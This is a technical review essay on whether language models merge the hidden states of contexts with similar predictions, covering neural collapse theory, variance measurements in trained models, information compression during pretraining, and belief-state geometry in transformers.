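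In the simplest language, a context has an ID, a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape, such as "768 dark-red small-circle". The next token names the basic colour and shape, here "red-circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight possible next tokens, and the training set contains 800 contexts. Red circles and red squares have different next tokens, so their labels don't connect them.

The researchers measured how similar the final states were for each pair of contexts, then calculated how well these similarities correlated with two possible patterns. In the semantic pattern, the similarity of two contexts is the number of attributes they share (0, 1 or 2). In the label pattern, it depends only on whether they have the same next token.

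After 30 epochs, the states closely followed the semantic pattern, and in some models the peak correlation was close to 1. The states for red circles were more similar to those for red squares than to those for blue stars. With further training, this correlation fell and the correlation with the label pattern rose. By 10,000 epochs, the states had moved towards the symmetric arrangement that neural collapse predicts. Larger models followed the semantic pattern more closely early in training and the label pattern more closely later, so the early clustering was not simply the result of the states' limited capacity.

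The other two languages are more like natural ones:

- In the second language, a context is a simple sentence without its object. The classes of the subject and the verb together determine the class of the object, and some verb classes are much more common than others. There were 10,000 training contexts. The semantic pattern again appeared early and weakened later, but the states still showed some structure beyond the labels at the end.
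- In the third language, sentences have a tree structure marked by brackets. The next token must belong to the same category as an earlier token, and its position in the tree determines which one. The semantic pattern peaked later than in the simplest language and was still faintly visible after 10,000 epochs, especially in models with only 8 or 16 coordinates.

In the colour language, contexts with the same next token also share all their attributes, so states that merely reflect the labels could look semantic. When the researchers left out all pairs with the same next token to check for this, the semantic pattern still rose and then fell. Earlier layers in the colour language could keep the semantic structure even as the final layer lost it.

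The researchers explain the early clustering with a much simpler model. It sums the learned vectors, one for each token or attribute in the context, rescales the result to length 1 and passes it to the head. In a simulation with 40 contexts, five for each combination of colour and shape, the vector for "red" is part of 20 contexts, while the vector for each ID is part of only one. Training on any red context changes the shared "red" vector, which also moves the other red contexts.

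A theorem in the paper quantifies this for the first step of gradient descent. With five contexts per combination and a fixed, symmetric head, the state of a red circle moves towards the row for "red-circle" with a weight of 11, towards each of the four rows that share its colour or shape with a weight of 5, and towards the other three with a weight of 0. Of the weight of 11, 10 comes from the shared vectors and only 1 from the ID. The theorem assumes that the initial predictions are nearly uniform and that the initial states are almost unrelated to the correct rows.

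Later in training, the ID vectors matter more. Each one can move a single context without affecting the others, so the simple model can eventually place every state anywhere, as the free-vector model can. A second theorem shows that if gradient descent reaches the global optimum, every state points exactly along its correct row. Rescaling to length 1 replaces weight decay here. Without the rescaling, according to the paper, the states keep their semantic structure even at the end.

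So words that two contexts share can make their states more similar, whatever comes next. In the merging view, the similarity depends only on the continuation. The effect of shared words may also explain how A and B could end up closer to each other than to an unrelated context, although their predictions must differ. Shared words have the most influence early in training, but the labels determine the final arrangement of the states.

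Distinctions that do come from the labels also seem to emerge gradually. In the 2025 thesis *The implicit geometry of language*, Zhao found that coarse ones, such as parts of speech, emerged early and finer categories followed.

### How far the theory reaches

In the free-vector model, all contexts with the same continuation are equally easy to merge. A real network computes its states from the words, so merging "The capital of France is" with a riddle whose answer is "Paris" may take far more training than merging it with C. Because the free-vector model leaves this out, it can't produce the early clustering seen in the experiments with artificial languages.

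*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) partly answers this objection. It analyses complete networks with weight decay and shows that the best solutions approach neural collapse as the number of layers grows, so collapse isn't just a result of leaving the network out of the analysis. But it doesn't establish that training finds these solutions, or how long that would take.

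Training time is the more serious problem for language models. *Structure Before Collapse* trained its transformers for 10,000 passes over the same few thousand contexts, whereas developers train large models mostly on text used once or a few times. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that current models do not reach the training floor. *Structure Before Collapse* leaves open what happens when no training data are repeated.

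Fresh data should change the end state as well as the speed. If a model never sees the same example twice, it can't lower its average loss by memorising which word happened to follow a particular context. Merging A with "She has always dreamed of" would then make the model's later predictions worse. The midpoint argument still applies to contexts whose true next-token distributions are the same, but the pull toward merging them is only as strong as the weight decay or similar pressure on their states. The states for A and C should therefore be close, but they may not coincide. How close they get in practice has to be measured in trained language models.

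## How far representations collapse in trained language models

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) looked for neural collapse in 230 small transformers with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. They treated each token as a class and every context before it as an example of that class, so A and C would both be examples of "Paris". They trained the models on TinyStories for up to ten epochs and varied the number of layers, the width (the number of coordinates in each hidden state) and the strength of weight decay.

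Full collapse was unlikely. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, but the states of even the widest models had only 1,024 coordinates. Different tokens can also follow the same context. More than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows only about three-quarters of the time. A model gives this opening one state, which can't equal both the average state for contexts followed by a comma and the average for contexts followed by some other token.

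To measure collapse, we can compare how widely each token's states scatter with how far apart the tokens' averages are. Let μ_c be the average state for token c and σ_c² the average squared distance of its states from μ_c. For two tokens c and d, the standard measure is

(σ_c² + σ_d²) / (2‖μ_c − μ_d‖²)

This measure tends to zero as the states collapse. Wu and Papyan divided it by the squared distance once more, to give extra weight to tokens that are hard to tell apart, and averaged over all pairs. The average was lower in wider models and, to a lesser extent, in deeper ones. Stronger weight decay and more training, up to about six epochs, also lowered it. The collapse remained partial, but models with lower values tended to predict unseen stories better. Among 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of their training data, the measure accounted for about 19% of the variation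 in validation loss.

The extra division makes the measure depend on scale. Doubling every state multiplies the variances by 4 and the fourth power of the distance by 16, so the measure falls to a quarter of its value even though the arrangement of the states is the same. In wider and longer-trained models, the token averages lay further from the overall average, so some of the reported collapse may come from longer vectors.

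Bruno Abrahao ran into this problem in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*. The measure with the extra division made the largest Pythia model appear 145 times more collapsed than the smallest. The difference in width alone contributed a factor of 64, and the trend was flat or slightly reversed under the standard measure. The version published in July 2026 instead uses shares of the total variance, which don't depend on scale.

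### Where the variance lies

Abrahao studied 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model read Wikipedia articles, and Abrahao grouped the contexts by the token that came next in the article. The states came from the layer before the final one. A clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorted the tokens into ten broad categories according to their average states. The total variance is exactly the sum of three parts:

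- the variance among contexts with the same next token
- the variance among token averages within a category
- the variance among category averages.

Suppose eight equally common contexts have the states (±1, ±1, ±3). The first sign gives the next token's category, the second gives the token within that category, and the third separates the two contexts that have the same next token. The three coordinates have variances of 1, 1 and 9, so 82% of the variance is among contexts with the same next token. The shares of variance in Pythia-70m are almost the same as in this example.

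| Model | Contexts with the same next token | Tokens within a category | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In every model except GPT-2 XL, 79–91% of the variance was among contexts with the same next token and 4–12% was between categories. GPT-2 XL differs because its category averages lie almost on a single line. Trained language models are far from the end state that neural collapse theory predicts for contexts that occur only once, in which none of the variance would be among contexts with the same next token.

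Larger models were not consistently closer to that state either. As models grew, the share between categories tended to fall in the Pythia and Qwen families but rise in GPT-2. The shares hardly changed when Abrahao used far more text and raised the number of tokens covered from about 550 to over 24,000, or when the text came from the Pile instead of Wikipedia.

But we can't tell from a large first share whether contexts with the same next-token *distribution* have merged. This share also includes the distance between A and "She has always dreamed of", even though "Paris" can have very different probabilities after the two. Pairs like A and C, which the merging view is about, could be very close together without changing these figures much.

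The categories are also less distinct than the clustering suggests. K-means finds clusters in any cloud of points that is longer in some directions than in others. On random points with the same overall shape as the real token averages, it produced 57–92% as much apparent clustering as on the real ones. Grouping tokens by part of speech, which requires no clustering, divided the variance similarly.

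### A lower limit on the variance

Abrahao interprets the variance as contextual information the model needs for its predictions, and proves a lower bound on the variance for a category of two tokens. The bound applies to all contexts in which either token comes next.

Let the tokens be "Paris" and "Rome", and let u be the difference between their rows in the output head. If the next token is one of these two, the model gives "Paris" the probability

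q(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−u·h))

where h is the hidden state. Let q̄ be the average of q(h) over the category's contexts. The information I is the average KL divergence from q(h) to q̄, so it measures how much the context changes the model's choice between the two tokens. Finally, let D be the average squared distance of the states from their mean, and let R be any number at least as large as the length of u. The theorem is

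D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

The proof begins by turning information into variance. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, the KL divergence for a single context satisfies

q ln(q/q̄) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − q̄)] ≤ (q − q̄)² / [q̄(1 − q̄)]

Averaging over contexts turns the left side into I and the numerator on the right into the variance of q. So

Var(q) ≥ q̄(1 − q̄) I

The next step goes from probabilities to scores. The slope of q as a function of u·h is q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. For any two contexts, the difference in q is therefore at most a quarter of the difference in u·h. Squaring this and averaging over pairs of contexts drawn independently gives

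Var(q) ≤ Var(u·h)/16

because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance on both sides.

The last step goes from scores to states. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared deviation of u·h from its mean is at most ‖u‖² times the squared distance of h from the mean state. Averaging gives

Var(u·h) ≤ ‖u‖² D ≤ R² D

Combining the three results gives R² D ≥ Var(u·h) ≥ 16 Var(q) ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I, and dividing by R² completes the proof.

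If A and B are equally common and the model predicts them perfectly, q̄ is 0.5 and I is 0.595 nats. With R equal to 2, D must be at least 0.595. For two equally common states separated by a distance d, D is d²/4, so A and B must be at least 1.54 apart. The actual minimum distance is 3.89, because the difference between the head's two scores must be 3.89 for one state and −3.89 for the other. The proof therefore gives a valid but rather low bound, even with only two states.

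The theorem uses the model's own predictions, whether or not they are right, so the loss doesn't appear in it. The theorem depends on the scale of the head, as does the distance bound derived from low loss. Because D is an average over contexts, a model can satisfy the theorem and still give some pair of contexts the same representation.

Despite the paper's title, the theorem doesn't forbid the original kind of neural collapse. Suppose all contexts followed by "Paris" share one state and all contexts followed by "Rome" share another. D is positive because the two states differ, so the model can satisfy the limit with no variance among contexts that have the same next token. The theorem only rules out merging the whole category into one state when the choice between its tokens depends on context. The loss argument provides the obstacle to full collapse within a token.

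For categories with more than two tokens, the result is a conjecture. Abrahao expects the constant to shrink as categories grow, which would make the limit 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for categories of about 500 tokens. Proving the conjecture would therefore give little information about the actual amount of variance in such categories.

### Which variance follows the information

Abrahao tested the two-token inequality on the most prominent pair of tokens in each category, using four models and several ways of forming categories. The test used the variance of the difference between the two tokens' scores, Var(u·h), which can be computed directly from the model's outputs. The inequality held for all 286 pairs, but because it is a theorem, this result mainly checks the calculation.

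The median variance was 21 times the lower limit, so the theorem explains only a small part of how far the scores spread. The variance and the information had a rank correlation of 0.94 across pairs. This high correlation is not very surprising, because both quantities come from the same scores, and scores that vary more usually make the probabilities vary more too.

The main experiment used whole categories. For each category, Abrahao estimated how much the context helps the model choose among the category's tokens. Abrahao rescaled the model's probabilities to add up to one within the category, then subtracted their average entropy from the entropy of their average. The result would be zero if the model gave "a" and "the" equal probabilities in every context, and ln 2 if it was certain of "a" in half of the contexts and certain of "the" in the other half.

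This estimate correlated positively with the variance among token averages in all 16 combinations of four models and four sets of categories. The rank correlations were 0.58–0.85 with 20 or 50 clusters or with parts of speech, and 0.39–0.75 with ten clusters, where each model provides only ten data points. The token averages were furthest apart in categories where the context almost determines the word, such as the category containing "a" and "the".

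Abrahao ran several checks for other explanations:

- Categories could differ simply in size or frequency. With 50 clusters, the correlation was still 0.755 after adjusting for the number of tokens, their total frequency and how evenly the occurrences were divided among them.
- The information estimate and the states come from the same model, so they might be related automatically. Estimating the information from word counts in the text instead gave a correlation of 0.68. With parts of speech as categories, one model's information also predicted the variance in another model, for all 12 ordered pairs of models.
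- The clusters come from the states themselves. Categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that groups words by meaning, gave correlations of 0.64–0.83.
- The layer might matter. In the final layer, the relationship held in three of the four models. The exception was GPT-2, where a few extremely large coordinates dominate the variance.

The *total* variance within a category, which is the quantity D that the theorem bounds, showed no consistent relationship with the information. This is compatible with the theorem, because D can be far above its lower bound for many other reasons. The state has to determine the probabilities of all tokens, and most of its variation may be unrelated to the choice within one category.

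But it does mean the theorem can't explain the main correlation by itself. Abrahao suggests a link through the head. The information forces the states to spread out along u, the difference between two tokens' rows in the head, and in these models a token's row and its average state tend to vary together. Spread along u would then show up as distance between token averages. This is plausible, but nobody has proved a limit for that part of the variance alone.

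Differences between token averages seem to follow what prediction requires. The variance among contexts with the same next token is much larger, and there is no comparable evidence of what it encodes or how much of it prediction requires, so the evidence does not support the broader claim that the variance as a whole is stored information.

### Category structure during pretraining

Abrahao tracked the share of variance between categories using copies of the Pythia models that their developers saved throughout training. The share stayed near 3% for the first 16 training steps, then rose several-fold between steps 32 and 64. It peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and fell to about 6% somewhere between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of the six model sizes, it then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In Pythia-160M, for example, it rose from 6.5% at step 4,000 to 11.4% at step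 143,000. It recovered only slightly in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and not at all in Pythia-1B. Abrahao has no explanation for the Pythia-1B result.

A second model, OLMo-2-1B, followed a similar course over a much longer training run:

| Training tokens | Share of variance between categories |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| About 1 billion | 20.1% |
| 21 billion | 8.3% |
| 1.3 trillion | 12.4% |
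| 4 trillion | 10.8% |

Abrahao set four criteria before running this replication, and three were met. The early peak, the later recovery, and the matching dip and rise in the variance among contexts with the same next token were all large enough. The fourth required the standard measure of collapse to end at 1.3 times its minimum or higher, but it ended at 1.21 times.

The categories came from the final checkpoint, so they might fit late checkpoints better than middle ones, which could produce an apparent recovery. But for OLMo-2-1B, using fixed parts of speech as the categories gave the same pattern, with a peak of 12.8%, a low of 5.0% and a recovery to 8.4%.

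We can't tell from these shares whether the categories moved closer together in the middle of training, because the distance between them could have grown while the states within each category spread out even faster.

The early rise resembles the clustering by meaning in *Structure Before Collapse*, but those clusters mostly dissolved during long training on repeated examples. In Pythia and OLMo-2, category structure partly returned while the loss kept improving. This fits the prediction that fresh text changes the end state, because category information still helps predict text the model has not seen. Abrahao gives a similar explanation but tested it only by observation. A more direct test would be to train the same model separately on repeated text and on fresh text.

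### Does pretraining discard the input?

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue for a seemingly opposite conclusion, that pretraining is lossy compression in which a model first gains information about its input and then discards what it doesn't need for prediction. The information bottleneck theory of deep learning predicts this sequence. In that theory, an ideal representation Z keeps only the information in the input X that helps predict the output Y.

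By the injectivity theorem, a transformer with exact arithmetic almost surely discards nothing, so any measured loss of information must depend on looking at the states more coarsely. Conklin and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. They rescale every hidden state to length 1, which leaves only its direction.
2. They choose 100 random directions and compute the cosine similarity between the state and each of them. Softmax turns these similarities into 100 weights that sum to one, so each state belongs partly to several regions.
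3. They average the weights over all states in a layer and compute the entropy of the result. A high entropy means that the states spread over many regions. They then average over layers.
4. They repeat the calculation for each group of states with the same input and subtract the groups' average entropy from the overall entropy, weighting each group by its frequency.

The result estimates the information about the input. Long contexts almost never recur, so "the same input" here means the same current token or the same last two, three or four tokens. To estimate the information about the output, the researchers group the states by the tokens that follow.

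They applied this method to 10,000 samples of web text at successive checkpoints of OLMo2 7B. Information about the current token and information about the following token both rose at first. Around the time the loss began to level off, information about the current token started to fall, while information about the following token stayed roughly constant. With groups based on three or four tokens, both fell. The 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

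Smaller models often didn't go through the second phase, compression. OLMo2 1B completed the first phase, then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the ideal. Among the Pythia models, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did compress, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still gaining information late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger model had too little training, since both Pythia models were trained on only about 7.5% as much text as OLMo2 1B. That may be right, but it makes the two-phase account harder to refute, because they can attribute a missing second phase to too few parameters or too little data.

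A fall in this estimate needn't mean that contexts have merged. For example, suppose there are only two regions and two equally common current tokens, "is" and "of". Early in training, the model puts every state for "is" in one region and every state for "of" in the other, so the information about the current token is at its maximum. Later, the model arranges states by what comes next, and half of each token's states are in each region. The information is now zero, but A and B, which both end in "is" and started in the same region, may now be in different ones.

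In this example, the estimate falls because states with the same current token have spread out. It could also fall because all the states have crowded together, which would be closer to real merging, and the estimate alone can't show which happened. Other results in the paper favour spreading. In the larger OLMo2 models, less of the measured information was about the current token and more was about the tokens before it. Across 47 models, those with less information about the current token and more about the preceding few tended to do better on benchmarks.

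So the two papers are compatible. Abrahao groups states by the *next* token and measures distances in one layer, while Conklin and colleagues group them by the *current* tokens and measure directions across all layers. If states reflected the wider context more and the current token less, contexts with the same next token would vary widely, and information about the current token would fall. The two measurements can also differ within one model. The category structure of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model clearly rose and fell, but the model never achieved lasting compression.

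The larger models are described as close to "optimal" compression because their ratio of output information to input information is close to 1. A ratio of 1 is a simplified limit, used because the exact limit is too hard to compute for natural language. The ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average benchmark performance, so it seems to capture something useful, but it doesn't measure what share of the whole context a state preserves.

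### Tokens that nearly merge

Averages over thousands of contexts could hide pairs whose representations are almost identical. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) looked for such pairs by swapping a single token in a sentence, such as "their" for "there", "1847" for "1849", or "ibuprofen" for "acetaminophen". They compared the two hidden states for the swapped token at every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model.

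The average distance was near zero in most layers and grew only in the last few. Numbers were the closest, and remained close even in the final layer. Jaiswal and colleagues call this contextual collapse, and argue that it limits what later parts of the network can do. Suppose two states are δ apart and a feed-forward network can magnify differences by a factor of at most L. Its outputs are then at most Lδ apart. If the right outputs are C apart, the error on at least one of them must be

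(C − Lδ)/2

or more. With δ at 0.01, L at 10 and C at 1, the error is at least 0.45.

The argument is sound for one network with a fixed L, but the measurements don't support the paper's stronger claim that the middle layers permanently erase the distinction. The tokens before the swapped one are the same in both sentences, and the causal mask hides those after it. So if the two states at the swapped position were exactly equal in one layer, they would be equal in every later layer. The distances grow again near the end, so the middle layers must have kept a difference large enough for the last layers to amplify.

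The distances are also raw figures, so they may be small in the middle layers partly because the vectors there are short.

The pattern in the final layer is roughly what we would expect from the loss argument. Different words follow "their" and "there", so a model has to separate the two to predict well. The text after "1847" is usually much like the text after "1849", so merging the representations of the two years would rarely affect the model's prediction of the next token.

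Jaiswal and colleagues then changed the architecture so that every layer could add a learned vector that depends only on the current token. In the new model, TIDE, the swapped tokens were further apart, especially from the middle layers onwards and for numbers. Adding different vectors for different tokens at every layer almost guarantees this. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 61.4 to 63.7 in the largest 1-billion-parameter version.

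It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from separating similar tokens. TIDE also adds parameters for each token, which can help the model learn more from the few examples of rare tokens. The loss fell by 0.421 nats on rare tokens and by only 0.075 on common ones, so better training of rare tokens could explain much of the gain.

Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity*, collected 1,668 occurrences each of the very common words "is", "are", "was" and "were". They trained a linear classifier to identify the word from a model's internal vectors. They compared an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model with their own design, LIMe, in which attention can draw on all earlier layers as well as the current one.

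The clearest results for LIMe concern value vectors, which each layer computes from the hidden states and attention then averages. In the later layers, the classifier identified the word almost perfectly from LIMe's value vectors but much less accurately from the ordinary model's. LIMe's value vectors were also more varied, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was about 1% lower. Its advantage was larger on some artificial tasks. On arithmetic expressions with six numbers, a very small LIMe model answered 71.6% correctly, compared with 41.3% for an ordinary model.

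LIMe's hidden states showed no such advantage. Their variety did not differ significantly from that of the ordinary model's hidden states, and the classifier was sometimes less accurate on them. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore limit their claim about collapse to value vectors. In LIMe, a later layer can get a word's identity directly from an earlier layer, so the hidden state doesn't have to carry it through the whole network.

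## Whether the state must keep differences that matter only later

Attention in any transformer can draw on earlier tokens, just as a later layer in LIMe can draw on earlier layers. This matters for contexts that have similar next-token distributions but lead to different text further on. After "Marie grew up in Paris. She" and "Marie grew up in Rome. She", much the same words can come next, but a later sentence is more likely to mention the Seine in the first text and the Tiber in the second. Merging the two final states would hardly raise the loss on the next token, but it might raise the loss on later tokens.

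### Same next token, different future

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a source that repeats a three-token pattern: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. It might produce 011010011. The source has three hidden states, one for each place in the pattern. An observer who starts reading at an unknown place gives each state a probability of 1/3.

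Suppose the observer reads 01. The 0 can't be the random bit, because a random bit is always followed by a 0. So 01 must be the fixed pair, and the next token is random. Now suppose the observer reads 10. If the 1 was fixed and the 0 was random, a 0 comes next. If the 1 was random and the 0 was fixed, a 1 comes next. The two cases are equally likely, so the next token is again 0 or 1 with equal probability.

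The two contexts have the same next-token distribution, but the probabilities of the next *two* tokens differ:

| Next two tokens | After 01 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 50% | 0% |
| 01 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 11 | 0% | 25% |

The total variation distance is 0 for one token and 0.75 for two.

### Belief states and causal states

A belief state is the probability distribution over the source's hidden states, given the context. After 01, the belief state is (0, 0, 1), where the entries are the probabilities that the next token is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 and the random bit. After 10, it is (½, ½, 0).

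Bayes' rule updates the belief b to b′ when a token x arrives:

b′ = b T⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of b T⁽ˣ⁾)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the source, when in hidden state i, emits x and moves to hidden state j. If a 0 follows 10, the belief changes from (½, ½, 0) to (0, 1, 0), because the new 0 must be the fixed 0, and the fixed 1 comes next. This source has only seven possible belief states, and the observer always knows the source's place in the pattern after at most three tokens.

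A causal state is a set of contexts that have the same distribution over the whole future. The contexts 00 and 100 belong to the same causal state because the next token after both is the fixed 1, while 01 and 10 belong to different causal states. The term comes from computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

Contexts with the same belief state always have the same causal state, because the belief determines the probability of every continuation. But contexts with the same causal state can have different belief states if the source has redundant hidden states. For example, if we split one of the three hidden states into two identical copies, two beliefs could differ only in how they divide probability between the copies, and both would give every continuation the same probability.

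### The case for keeping the difference

Training scores a model on every token of a text, so a difference between contexts that doesn't affect the next prediction can still affect a later one. A recurrent network computes each new state from the previous state and the latest token, without access to earlier tokens, so it can use that difference later only if its state keeps it.

Suppose that a recurrent network gives 01 and 10 the same state. This need not increase its loss on the next token, but it does increase its loss on the one after. If a 0 comes next, the token after that is certain to be 0 following 010 and 1 following 100. The network is in the same state either way, so its best prediction is 50/50, which adds 0.693 nats to the loss. If a 1 comes next instead, the token after that is certain to be 0 in one case and random in the other, and a shared prediction adds 0.216 nats. On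 average, merging the two states adds 0.455 nats to the loss on the second token.

Shai and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield, which implies that the state of a recurrent network with the lowest possible loss must keep all the information from the past that helps predict the future. So, at least in recurrent networks, the argument that low loss requires different states for contexts with different next-token predictions also applies to contexts whose predictions differ only for later tokens.

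The required distance may be much smaller, though. If one update can multiply the distance between two states by at most L, a difference that matters n tokens later can be Lⁿ times smaller than one that matters now. If L is 3, the minimum distance for a difference that matters ten tokens later is about 59,000 times smaller.

Shai and colleagues call the implication "much less obvious" for transformers. They hypothesize that a transformer with the lowest possible loss needs the same information somewhere across its layers at each position, and they say their experiments support this.

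### Belief states in trained transformers

The first experiment used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, it stays in the same hidden state 90% of the time and emits the current state's preferred token 85% of the time. An observer can therefore never be completely sure of the hidden state. The observer's belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, and each token has its own rule for moving that point. Applying these rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself.

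Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. They used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the 64 coordinates of the final hidden state, and the predictions closely reproduced the fractal. The match improved during training, and it held when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the regression mapped every context to the centre of the triangle, so it could not have imposed the fractal on arbitrary data.

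This result doesn't show that transformers keep differences that matter only later. In Mess3, different beliefs always give different next-token distributions, so the loss on the next token is enough to make a model distinguish them.

The second source, Random-Random-XOR, is a better test because many of its 36 possible belief states share a next-token distribution. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Shai and colleagues again recovered the beliefs from the transformer and measured the distance between each pair. These distances closely matched those between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) but not those between the next-token distributions (R² = 0.31).

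However, they could recover the beliefs only by joining the hidden states of all the layers into one long vector. The regression on the final layer alone did poorly, which fits their explanation that the last layers can discard distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token.

Joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier. But the regression's errors shrank as the transformer's loss fell, so the extra inputs can't explain the whole result. A low loss doesn't require the transformer to represent the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention one with hand-chosen weights that predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly without doing so.

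They also didn't test whether the transformer uses the directions the regression found, as *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out. The sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moves closer to real language by adding a hidden variable with eight values to natural-looking text. A linear regression on the trained model's hidden states recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs.

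### How attention computes a belief

Bayes' rule processes tokens one at a time, whereas attention combines them all at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how one-layer transformers bridge this gap on Mess3. They found that attention starts from the belief an observer would hold without any context and adds a separate correction for each token:

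belief = π + Σ [P(S | zₛ) − π]

Here π is the starting belief, and P(S | zₛ) is the distribution over the current hidden state S given only the token zₛ at position s. The correction from a token n places back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability that the source moves to one particular other hidden state, so older tokens receive less weight. Piotrowski and colleagues predicted this pattern from the source and found it in the trained attention weights.

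The sum only approximates Bayes' rule, because the right correction for one token depends on the others. In the version of Mess3 that Shai and colleagues used, a single token raises the probability of the hidden state that prefers it from 0.33 to 0.85. When the same token occurs twice in a row, adding the two corrections gives a "probability" of 1.29, while the correct value is 0.97.

In the trained transformers, the vectors after attention formed a fractal that clearly differed from the true one. The feed-forward network then stretched and compressed it into roughly the true shape. The formula matched the vectors after attention well when the source's tokens gave weak or moderate evidence about the hidden state, but less well when the evidence was stronger.

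When x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the correction from a token should alternate between positive and negative as the token gets older. Attention weights can't be negative, so a transformer with one attention head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted less well. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other supplied the negative ones.

A transformer can compute a belief at one position directly from the earlier tokens, without first storing a complete belief at each earlier position. Piotrowski and colleagues tested this only on Mess3, so they did not examine different beliefs that give the same next-token distribution.

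### Fitting beliefs into a hidden state

Shai and colleagues suggested that a model with the lowest possible loss needs about as many coordinates as the smallest process that could generate its data has hidden states. Natural language presumably has far more hidden states than a language model has coordinates. If so, the model would have to discard a great deal of information.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) report in *Transformers learn factored representations* that factoring can avoid much of this loss. They ran five small sources in parallel and combined their outputs into single tokens, without marking which part of a token came from which source. Each source has a three-dimensional state, so a general belief about all five needs 3⁵ − 1, or 242, dimensions. But if the sources are independent given the tokens, a model can track each one separately in 2 dimensions, for a total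 of 10. In a transformer with 120 coordinates per hidden state, about 11 dimensions came to account for 95% of the variance. Transformers with 480 coordinates, enough for the general belief, also used the compact form.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the beliefs about the five sources depend on each other, so a factored belief, which tracks each source separately, loses information. For example, if two sources can each be in state A or B, a factored belief that gives both states equal probability in each source can't show whether the sources are probably in the same state. Even so, the transformers first settled on about 10 dimensions and only later expanded to recover the missing information.

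This is good evidence that training can temporarily merge contexts that minimizing the loss would keep apart. It doesn't test differences that matter only later, because each source's belief corresponded one-to-one with the distribution of its next output.

### A perfect predictor without belief states

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn et al., 2024) proves that perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee a belief state at the input to the output head. The paper uses "belief state" more broadly, to mean any vector from which one could sample the entire future with the right probabilities.

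Their counterexample, Theorem 3 in the paper, has only two possible texts, ACA and BCB, each with a probability of ½. A perfect predictor can use these states:

| Context | State | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | (−1, −1) | A or B, 50% each |
| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

The first token has an unavoidable loss of 0.693 nats, and the others have zero loss. But A and B share a state, so nothing computed from that state alone can determine whether CA will follow, as it does after A, or CB, as it does after B.

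A recurrent network that gave A and B the same state couldn't give AC and BC different states, because it would compute both from that shared state and the same token, C. The predictor in the example instead computes each state from the whole context.

In the transformers that Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem covers, the states for A and B have probability zero of being exactly equal. But they could be arbitrarily close without affecting the loss, so the counterexample still shows that no minimum distance between them is necessary.

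Predicting further ahead doesn't necessarily force the state to keep these differences. In a second counterexample by Hu, Ahn and colleagues, the texts are DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, all equally likely. The last two tokens match after D and differ after S. After either first token, the second and third tokens are each equally likely to be A or B. A model that predicts each future token separately can therefore be perfect while giving D and S the same state, even though D and S are never followed by the same pair of tokens.

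Other training objectives do require belief states. Hu, Ahn and colleagues add a second encoder that reads the end of a text backwards. The model has to use a beginning and an end to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. A perfect model of this kind could sample the rest of the text in reverse from the state for the beginning alone, so that state must contain all the information the beginning gives about the rest.

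*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) introduces NextLat, which trains a small additional network to predict a transformer's next hidden state from its current hidden state and the next token. NextLat rules out the first counterexample. If A and B shared a state, the additional network would receive the same input in both texts when C arrives, so it couldn't predict both of the different states that follow.

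Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on TinyStories, with either ordinary next-token prediction or NextLat, then used linear classifiers to predict tokens up to 20 places ahead from the transformers' final states. The NextLat model matched the ordinary model on the next token, and the classifiers predicted distant tokens better from its states. So the ordinary model's final states either left out some information about later tokens or held it in a form that was harder for a linear classifier to read.

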